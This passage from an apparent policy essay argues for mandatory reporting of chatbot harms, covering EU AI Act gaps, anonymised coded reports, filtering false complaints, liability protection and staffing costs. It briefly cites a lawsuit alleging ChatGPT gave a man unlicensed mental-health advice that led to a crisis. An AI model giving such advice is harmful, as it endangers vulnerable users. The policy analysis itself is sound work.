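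The EU's AI Act may cover a general-purpose assistant because of the model behind it, but it doesn't class a companion app as "high-risk" merely because people confide in it. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, while reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Nobody would have a duty to connect one man's death reported to a national authority in Dublin with another's reported to the AI Office in Brussels. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duties outside the EU, California and New York.

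### Privacy, lawsuits and cost

The most serious objection is privacy. A useful report may contain a person's delusions, sexual history and quarrels with a wife who never agreed to be included. Most of the counting needs only coded fields such as the model version, the type of event and its severity. These can go to a regulator without the user's name, while the transcript stays sealed until the user consents. The drawback is that people who fear surveillance may refuse to share their logs.

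A public reporting button would also attract complaints unrelated to harm, such as those about slow replies or political bias. European drug regulators already handle tens of thousands of false leads, and a language model could sort the obvious cases if people checked its work. Asking users whether a chatbot has harmed them could lead some to blame it for an ordinary bad week. Neutral questions, such as "Has anything changed in your sleep, work or relationships?", would reduce this risk.

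Companies may fear that each report will become evidence against them. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, and his lawyers would want to see any reports of similar events. American medical device rules partly address this fear by stating that a report isn't an admission that the device caused the event. A chatbot law could do the same, but it shouldn't shield the transcripts, because a company could then hide evidence in a case by reporting it. Reporting should also be compulsory for every large company, because under a voluntary scheme a company that reported honestly would look more dangerous than those that didn't.

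Industry groups worry about the burden. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association has urged that monitoring of medical AI should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states and fears that differing state laws would be hard to comply with. This concern is a good argument for one national reporting form with one set of definitions, which would also make the data far more useful.

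For a large company the workload looks modest. If one user in 100,000 files a report each year, and each report takes two hours to code and assess, a company with 900 million users would receive 9,000 reports a year and need 18,000 hours of work, or about 11 full-time staff. If reports were a hundred times as common, it would need about 1,100 people or would have to read only the serious reports and a sample of the rest. At the original rate, a start-up with 50,000 users would expect one report every two years. It could manage with a link to the national form, a record of which version each user had, and a named person to read the reports.
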